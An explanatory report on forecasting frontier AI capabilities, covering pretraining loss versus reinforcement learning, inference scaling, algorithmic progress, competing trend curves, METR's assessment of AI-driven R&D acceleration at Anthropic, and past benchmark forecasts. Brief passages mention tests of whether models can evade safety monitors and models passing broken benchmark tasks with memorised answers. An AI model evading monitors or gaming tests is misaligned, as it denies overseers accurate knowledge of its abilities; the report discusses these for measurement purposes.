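Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column of the table adds public estimates by Ho and colleagues, which are on a different scale.

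| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | 2.09 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's internal index. Outsiders can't check that index, but public estimates put these models in the same order with similar spacing. On the public scale, GPT-4o and o3 are 0.74 units apart, which was about 16 months of progress at the frontier. The pattern is similar but smaller among Anthropic's own models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

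GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A forecaster who knew only the losses would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it will be capable of, but doesn't limit how capable it can be.

The same table also contains evidence that pretraining matters. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 received the reasoning training that o1 and o3 did, and GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.027 lower, scored 10 points higher. But one pair of models can't establish how much a given fall in loss generally raises the score. If every fall of 0.027 added 10 points, OpenAI's fall of about 0.1 after GPT-5.2 would have added about 37. GPT-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch AI's public index, so the total would have been about 189, while the record in November 2026, held by an Anthropic model, was 174.

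METR noticed the same mismatch. OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in early 2026, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index did. In a note on 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. A developer could improve this ability while its loss stayed the same, then lower its loss while the ability improved more slowly. Techkoll reports that METR calls this a possible explanation and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

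### What reinforcement learning adds

OpenAI gave an early picture of how reinforcement learning scales when it announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On the AIME mathematics competition, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1, with the same pretraining loss, solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI's charts showed accuracy rising fairly steadily with the logarithm of the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The company left the amounts off the axis, so readers couldn't work out how much compute another ten points would take.

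Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) supplied actual amounts in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time, and described their results with this curve:

score = S + (A − S) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

S is the score before reinforcement learning, C is the compute used for it, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. M is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose S is 30%, A is 60%, B is 1 and M is 10,000 processor-hours. The score is 45% after 10,000 hours, 57% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points and the second adds about two.

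So the gains from a single method eventually level off. Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to the method raise the ceiling on performance, while others only help the model approach it sooner. They also fitted a curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run and used it to predict the second half well. This is encouraging for developers, who can run such tests themselves, but a twofold extrapolation on problems with checkable answers is much easier than forecasting the next frontier model.

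Compute for reinforcement learning may also have been able to grow much faster than total training compute for a limited period. If a developer raises reinforcement learning's share of training compute from 1% to 50%, the compute for reinforcement learning grows about a hundredfold while the total only doubles. After that, reinforcement learning compute can't grow much faster than the total. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time reported in November, about 3.6 months, shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

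Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the index's acceleration in 2024 roughly coincided with reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, attributes that acceleration to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once and then stayed at the new level.

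nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both changes and simply reached Anthropic later. The rival explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that coding agents had begun to accelerate its research. The data are sparse and noisy, so they can't decide between the two. They do suggest that a company's progress can change speed for reasons that don't show up in the size of its pretraining runs.

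### What a larger inference budget adds

A developer can also get better results from a model after its training is finished. In OpenAI's tests of o1, accuracy on the AIME rose from 74% with one attempt to 83% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. It reached 93% when they generated 1,000 answers and used a learned scoring function to choose among them. In OpenAI's charts, accuracy rose with the logarithm of thinking time, much as it did with the amount of reinforcement learning.

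Repeated attempts work best when something can recognise a correct answer. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one success. A programmer with a reliable test can keep the attempt that passes, but someone who asked for a business plan would have to read all ten. Extra attempts also don't help with tasks the model always fails, so they are less useful on a suite like METR's, where repeated runs usually gave the same result.

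Letting a model work for longer is different from starting again, because the model can find and correct its mistakes. Training a model to reason at length probably helps it gain more from a large inference budget, which would fit the AI Security Institute's finding that newer models gain more from extra tokens. A forecaster can't add up the gains from reinforcement learning and inference as if they were independent.

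### Better algorithms

A developer can lower pretraining loss by using more compute or by finding a better architecture, cleaner data or a more efficient way to train. OpenAI plotted its loss series against dates, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 2026 drop in loss came from larger training runs.

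Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three earlier estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, or a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold a year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated about sixfold, using capability scores from their scale that combines benchmarks.

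The estimates may differ partly because capability scores include gains from post-training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a developer could reproduce the capability of a 10^26 FLOP model with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. Models below a fixed compute threshold therefore become more capable over time. The estimated rate also changes the share of progress that comes from algorithms rather than compute. With training compute growing fourfold a year, algorithms would account for 56% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale if they improve sixfold a year, and 44% if they improve threefold.

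Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that outsiders may have underestimated algorithmic progress. If they believe a model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP when it took 10^26, they attribute some of its capability to a fivefold increase in compute that never happened. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that some of the Claude models below 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A developer could therefore use a large new data centre to improve its methods without training a record-sized model there.

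The rate could also change. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to discover them.

### The falling cost of a score

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For some scores, the cost has fallen much faster. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of getting 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

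These are costs of using a model, so a drop in them doesn't by itself show that training has become more efficient. Cheaper hardware and competition between companies can lower the price of an answer. Over-training a small model also lowers the cost of reaching a given score, although it makes training more expensive.

Because inference costs are falling, an expensive demonstration can be an early sign of an ability that will become widely affordable. If a model can do a task today only with $100 of inference, the same result should cost about $8 in a year at Epoch AI's average rate of decline. This calculation doesn't apply to tasks that no model can do at any price.

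### Pachocki's case for loss and Kaplan's for several measures

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree mainly about how developers should decide when to slow down. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and no company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Lorica argues that most AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data, so progress in that process is the key to understanding the advances built on it. He adds that loss has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cyber security.

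A developer can measure loss before post-training starts, when there is still time to change plans. Loss also reflects efficiency gains in pretraining that a compute limit would miss. For this reason, Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, thinks loss is a much better basis for pacing than compute, though he is unsure that it is exactly the right metric.

Kaplan supports sharing loss data but thinks a limit on loss would miss too much. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable. It could also push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. He would rather combine a capability score taken after post-training, such as the Epoch index, with tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors and a measure of how much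 AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the results, including those for models that outsiders can't use. Anyone tracking only public releases would miss the model with the lowest loss on Anthropic's curve, which Anthropic had deployed only internally.

The figures for GPT-4o and o3 are strong evidence for Kaplan's view that loss alone can't cap capability. They are weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which already includes other measurements. Kaplan's alternative also has weaknesses. Developers can train for the benchmarks in a capability index, a score taken after post-training arrives late, and there is no agreed way yet to measure how much AI speeds up research.

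Companies use different tokenizers and test on different text, so their losses would be hard to compare against a shared limit. Measuring loss per character on a common text would help, provided no developer trained on it. Setting a limit would still require evidence about which abilities appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, said that nobody had predicted where particular capabilities would fall on OpenAI's scale.

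### What news of a larger run supports

If a developer announces a pretraining run ten times as large as its last one, and its methods are at least as good as before, the loss should fall, and the developer can predict by how much. An outsider can reasonably expect a better starting point for post-training. Better algorithms alone would take about 15 months to provide the equivalent of ten times the compute if algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, and about 25 months if it grows threefold. The larger run brings forward roughly that much progress, if the extra compute is used well.

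A forecaster can't predict a benchmark score from pretraining loss alone. GPT-4.5 was a larger pretraining effort than GPT-4o, but it gained less than half as much as o3 did with no change in pretraining loss. The forecaster also needs to know how much reinforcement learning will follow pretraining, on which kinds of task, and how many tokens the tester will let the model use. When the developer keeps its training plans private, results from its previous models are the best available substitute.

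News that a company has delayed or cancelled a large training run is poor evidence that its models will stop improving. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models' index scores rose from 126 to 152.

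## Extending a trend into the future

Outsiders rarely know how much compute or reinforcement learning will go into the next generation of models, so most of them extend trends by date instead. They then have to decide what shape the trend has, and past results are of limited help because curves that nearly coincide over the past few years can be far apart two years from now.

### Three possible curves

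On an exponential curve, the time horizon doubles every D months, so after t months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D). A logistic curve starts out almost the same way but approaches a ceiling, K. If E is the value the exponential would have reached by a given date, the logistic curve gives:

horizon = E / (1 + E/K)

On a faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings fit into five years. No real trend can follow such a curve to its end, though the curve might describe a few years well.

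METR compared several trend shapes using models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. But METR's doubling times are shorter for recent models. Either the doubling time keeps shrinking, or it dropped around 2024 and has stayed constant since. The doubling times that ryan_greenblatt gave in August 2025 fit both possibilities.

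Later results fit a single change of rate at least as well as a steepening line. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development, includes a steepening line that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. A commenter in tdo's thread pointed this out in August 2025, when GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The doubling time in press reports from November 2026, about 3.6 months or roughly 110 days, is also no shorter than the 89 days METR had already found for models since 2024.

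### The case for a curve that levels off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that a logistic curve fits METR's data just as well as an exponential one. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 models, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had said that such a fit put the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

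A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. On METR's original suite, o3's time horizon was 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5's was 138 minutes in August. The fitted curve therefore implies a ceiling of about twice those values, or roughly three to four and a half hours.

The logistic curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But measuring error in minutes gives the old models almost no weight. Predicting 128 minutes for GPT-5 instead of 138 adds 100 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting one minute for the original GPT-4 instead of 5.4 adds only 19, despite being wrong by a factor of five. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which treats a factor of five the same at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested the curves only on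 the data used to fit them.

Their other argument depends less on the quality of the fit. They split progress into the ability of the base model and the gain from training it to reason:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-shaped curve over model release dates, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each ability contributes. In the fitted version, the base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to do so in June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

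Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of S-shaped curves that take off one after another can look exponential until the last one levels off. If AI progress works this way, a long exponential trend reflects breakthroughs arriving on time and will continue only if they keep arriving, which the researchers leave open. However, their proof covers a simplified case in which growth is fastest at the start and slows as each curve levels off, whereas METR's doubling times have become shorter.

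METR argues that the early part of a logistic curve doesn't determine its ceiling. When the time horizon is 5 hours, a logistic curve is 5% below the exponential if its ceiling is 100 hours, and 0.5% below if its ceiling is 1,000 hours. METR's estimates for individual models are often uncertain by a factor of two, so they can't distinguish these cases. Small errors in a few horizons can greatly change the fitted ceiling.

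A slowdown can also be hard to detect. When a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling, it is only one doubling below the exponential it first followed, which is within the error bars on many individual models' estimates. METR's statement that it has seen no slowdown is therefore compatible with a trend already well on its way to levelling off.

Models released since have ruled out the low ceiling. In December 2025, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite for Claude Opus 4.5, the model just after Ge and colleagues' data stopped. Claude Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours, and even the lower end of the interval Cotra quotes for it, 5.3 hours, is above the implied ceiling. METR estimates GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a work week.

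The predicted flattening from July 2026 hasn't appeared either, but the evidence against it is weaker. Most of the human completion times for METR's newest long tasks are estimates, so the data are least reliable where a recent bend would show. A logistic curve with a ceiling of a few thousand hours would fit everything METR has measured.

### How a difference in the rate grows

The table shows how much the horizon would grow at three constant doubling times: METR's original estimate, its January 2026 estimate for models since 2023, and the figure in November's press reports.

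| Months ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 | 3.3-fold | 6.9-fold | 10-fold |
| 24 | 11-fold | 48-fold | 102-fold |
| 36 | 35-fold | 330-fold | 1,024-fold |

Starting from a horizon of 40 hours, two years of growth would lead to about 430 hours (eleven working weeks) at the slowest rate and 4,060 hours (two working years) at the fastest. The range is wide even with METR's January estimate alone, because its 95% interval of 107 to 161 days per doubling allows anything from 23-fold to 113-fold growth over two years.

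By contrast, if today's true horizon is half the measured one, the forecast stays too high by a factor of two, and every later milestone arrives one doubling time late. Two forecasters who agree on today's horizon but use doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months will differ by a factor of four after about 15 months and a factor of nine after 24. For a forecast of more than a year or so, knowing the rate is usually more useful than measuring the latest model precisely. ErnestScribbler's finding that errors in the human times barely affect doubling times is reassuring, but it concerns the past rate and doesn't show that the rate will last.

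Ho and colleagues give an example with their capability scale. They extended the average pace of 0.55 units a year from October 2025 to October 2028, which gives a score of about 4.4. The increase is about twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. They convert the score to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula for the conversion is:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

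It gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4, so the weeks in the forecast seem to be weeks of around-the-clock work. In 40-hour weeks, the forecast would be close to a working year.

The forecast depends heavily on which period the slope is estimated from. The researchers also found that capability had been rising by 0.69 units a year since April 2024. Three years at that pace would add 0.4 units to the forecast and make the predicted time horizon nearly five times as long.

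### Detecting a change of pace

To look for such changes, Ho and colleagues fit the capability scores of frontier models with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The fit determines the date of the breakpoint as well as the slopes. They count an acceleration as detected if the later slope is more than twice the earlier one.

The method was tested on simulated data for which the answer was known. In one set of simulations, models suddenly began to improve two, four or eight times as fast, while benchmarks became harder at a steady rate. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which became about four times as long when noise rose from half the baseline level to four times that level. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did, and the size of the acceleration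 made surprisingly little difference.

In simulations with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time, and this false positive rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. This is probably partly because the software searches for the date where the line appears to bend most, and a short, noisy series usually appears to bend somewhere.

A false alarm rate that high makes a single detection hard to interpret. Suppose the pace doubles in 30 out of 100 periods and the method catches 27 of these. It would also raise about 27 false alarms in the other 70 periods, so only about half of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

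On the real data, Ho and colleagues found that the slope after April 2024 was 1.95 times the slope before, just under their threshold. The change was somewhat smaller in METR's series, where the doubling time fell from about seven months to about four in 2024, which is 1.75 times as fast. Ho and colleagues also checked what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. The old trend slightly underestimated progress over the following year, and every model that advanced the frontier in that year was a reasoning model.

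Agreement between two records is weaker evidence if they share a flaw, such as the change in the tests that Lewis suspects. METR's series may also have a distortion of its own. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, across which horizons should grow unusually fast. Frontier models passed through this range between GPT-4 and early 2025.

If this distortion were driving the trend, growth would have slowed once models' horizons passed 30 minutes, but it didn't. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.6 a year later, the horizon doubled about every five months, even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5.3 hours. The flat stretch may have exaggerated the jump in 2024, but it can't explain why growth stayed above the old rate.

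The frontier can also speed up without any individual company speeding up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes this effect in the revenue of frontier AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. Similarly, a chart of the best available model can steepen when a company that improves faster overtakes the leader. This acceleration ends once the faster company is in front, so a forecaster who assumed it would continue would overestimate later progress.

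### When AI speeds up AI research

If AI does a growing share of AI research, the past rate of progress is a poor guide to the next few years, because the rate depends on what the models can already do. Suppose research gets 25% faster with each step of progress that would have taken a year at the old pace. The next step then takes 0.8 years, the one after that 0.64, and progress keeps accelerating. But if each step also needs 25% more research than the last, because researchers have used up the easy improvements, the two effects cancel and the old trend continues.

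Nobody knows which effect is stronger. In a July note, METR (2026) tried to break the feedback into separate links, and found the most uncertain one to be the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress. METR considered several reasons why an acceleration might fade, found none overwhelming, and concluded that a long and rapid one can't be ruled out. Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, disagreed on how likely such an acceleration was. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers regard AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

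Figures on researchers' productivity don't settle the matter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. AI-written code can be wordier, and some of it does jobs nobody would have bothered with before.

Even when researchers really do work faster, overall research speeds up by less, because they also need compute for experiments. In another July note, METR (2026) guesses that researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive for overall research to go twice as fast. If the relationship is a power law, its exponent is about 0.55, and making researchers ten times as productive would make progress only about 3.6 times as fast.

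### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first detailed outside look at whether this feedback had begun. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and had access to internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

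METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that pace. AP (2026) instead summarised the finding as improvement twice as fast as a year ago.

The main public evidence of faster progress is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two of METR's possible explanations for the difference. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the rise since, or Anthropic may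 tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Much of the dispute is about Claude Mythos, a larger class of model that scored well above its predecessors. If Mythos was a one-off jump, the pace before and after it might be the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could support this reading, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's chart rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. If that is right, progress has sped up, but by less than METR's central estimate, and forecasters shouldn't expect the jump to repeat every year.

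The cause is harder to establish than the pace. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, and that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. One possible factor is large-scale reinforcement learning, which may have reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

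Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz infers that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. METR is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions could affect METR's future access to companies.

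Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of that report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

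The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra says she thinks the company has already crossed it, though she didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

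Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A pace that doubled once and then held steady would give two years of progress at the old rate every year, but there is no such limit if the pace doubles again each time capability rises by a fixed amount. One year of data from one company, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, is not enough to show which is happening.

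### What else could bend the trend

A shortage of chips would slow progress but probably wouldn't stop it. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would add around 0.3 capability units a year (with a range of 0.1 to 0.5) if training compute stayed fixed, compared with 0.55 when compute was growing too. On their central figures, a freeze on compute would therefore roughly halve the pace. Progress would slow further if researchers also had less compute for experiments, because algorithms would then improve more slowly.

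METR's July note also lists data and the compute needed to run models as possible bottlenecks. It raises the possibility that AI becomes good at research without becoming equally good at other work. In that case, a forecaster could see AI research speed up and still be wrong about the rest of the economy. Lorica reports that METR's November assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

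Money links several of these limits. Todd describes revenue as part of a flywheel, in which better models bring in more money, which buys more compute. The flywheel would slow if customers stopped paying for improvements. Developers would then have to finance larger training runs from investors or delay them, and benchmark scores would show the effect later, once the planned data centres were finished.

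Companies or governments could also slow progress deliberately. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so. But the company has said it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware. Forecasters can't work out the probability of such an agreement from past trends, so they have to estimate it separately.

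A complete six-month halt would delay the rest of the curve by six months. If developers stopped only large training runs and kept improving their methods, the next models might make up much of the delay at once. A halt in releases alone would flatten the public chart while unreleased models kept improving, and outsiders would need access like METR's to tell this from a halt in development.

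## How forecasts based on benchmarks have turned out

People have published forecasts of AI benchmark scores since at least 2020, and many can now be compared with the results. Forecasts for the end of 2025 were often close. Many forecasts for 2026 were too low, and hardly anyone expected the mathematical discoveries AI made that autumn.

### The first attempts

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) used the results of GPT-3, OpenAI's newest model at the time, to extrapolate how well larger models would do on language benchmarks. Finnveden forecast the score a model of a given scale should reach, but not when someone would build it. Most later forecasts use dates instead of scale. Finnveden later published follow-ups comparing the extrapolations with newer models' results.

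In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley ran a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores on several benchmarks for June 2022. Their median forecast for MATH, the set of competition problems, was 12.7%, and the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, they predicted 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%. Steinhardt himself had expected lower scores than the forecasters did.

A single release can determine how well a one-year forecast scores. The MATH result came from Minerva, a model that Google published in the last days of June, and the same forecast would have looked much better if the contest had closed a week earlier.

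### Six ways to predict a score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods and then used one of them to forecast how well AI agents would do in January 2026. Each method starts from either training compute or release date. Some predict the benchmark score directly, and others first predict a measure of general ability:

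ability = c × input + d

score = logistic(e × ability + f)

The researchers tried two measures of ability. One was the first principal component of a model's benchmark scores, which is much like the general factor Epoch AI found. The other was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They fitted the first equation only to frontier models because they wanted to predict the performance of the best available model rather than the average one.

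The back-test split 38 models into four groups by release date. Each method was fitted to the oldest group and used to predict the second, then fitted to the two oldest to predict the third, and finally fitted to the three oldest to predict the fourth. The table gives the typical error on six benchmarks in percentage points, measured as root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily.

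| Measure of ability | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct prediction) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave better forecasts than compute whenever the method included a measure of ability, perhaps because dates also reflect better algorithms, which compute figures leave out. Pimpale and colleagues used dates and Elo ratings for their real forecasts, since nearly every public model has a rating. They warn that some test periods lasted only two months, so the back-test gives little information about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

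"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that by early 2026, models would score about 55% on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold and 85% to 87% in the best public scaffolds. The gap was already large when the paper was written, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring about 33% in the paper's own scaffold and 62% in the best public one.

### A formula and a crowd

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews an AI Digest survey and reports the results for the end of 2025. The survey's 421 participants predicted scores on the three benchmarks that Pimpale and colleagues had chosen and on two others.

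| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Survey median for end of 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues for January 2026 | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | none | 72.6% |
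| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | none | 40.7% |

The formula and the crowd gave almost the same forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and their errors were in the same direction on each benchmark. The 55% forecast for the simple scaffold is still unscored because the 80.9% score came from a much better setup.

On RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of human experts, the crowd's forecast was far better than that of Pimpale and colleagues, who expected models to reach that level around December 2026, a year later than they did. The result fell within their 95% interval, but that interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so wide that a miss was very unlikely. They had warned that their method ignored the new reasoning models and might be too cautious. Some of the survey's participants had argued that reasoning models would do well on RE-Bench, which a formula fitted to older models couldn't reflect.

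Epoch AI suggests that participants underestimated Cybench scores partly because they didn't extend the existing trend. This can't be the whole explanation, since Pimpale and colleagues did extend it and their forecast was only four points higher than the participants'. Some participants also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

Participants could add an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and OSWorld, 86% to 87% of these intervals contained it, compared with 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. By this measure, participants were about as uncertain as they should have been. But fewer than half gave a valid interval. Everyone was also predicting the same five results, so one unusual model could have changed these percentages a lot.

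The participants were unusual too. Most worked or studied in AI, and half of all participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That half did about as well on the benchmark questions as the participants who expected it later. So accuracy in forecasting test scores a year ahead didn't help show whose long-term view was right.

Participants' forecasts were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the true figure. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

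### When the target breaks

The survey's median forecast was too high on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* had been even further off on that benchmark, predicting 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

Faulty tasks are a possible explanation. Epoch AI doubted this in its review, because it put the share of faulty tasks at 5% to 10% and at least one model had solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI's audit, published soon afterwards, implied that about 16% were faulty. The 87% and 16% figures could both be right, since models can pass faulty tasks with memorised answers. The forecasters' error may therefore have come mostly from misjudging the test rather than the models.

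Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark a month before that, and by then a 90% score would have meant little. The benchmark's failure mattered to OpenAI, whose *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering as an important part of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

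A forecaster who switched to SWE-bench Pro in February would have needed another target by the summer. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best score on the public part of the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that scores 80% must be passing some of the broken tasks.

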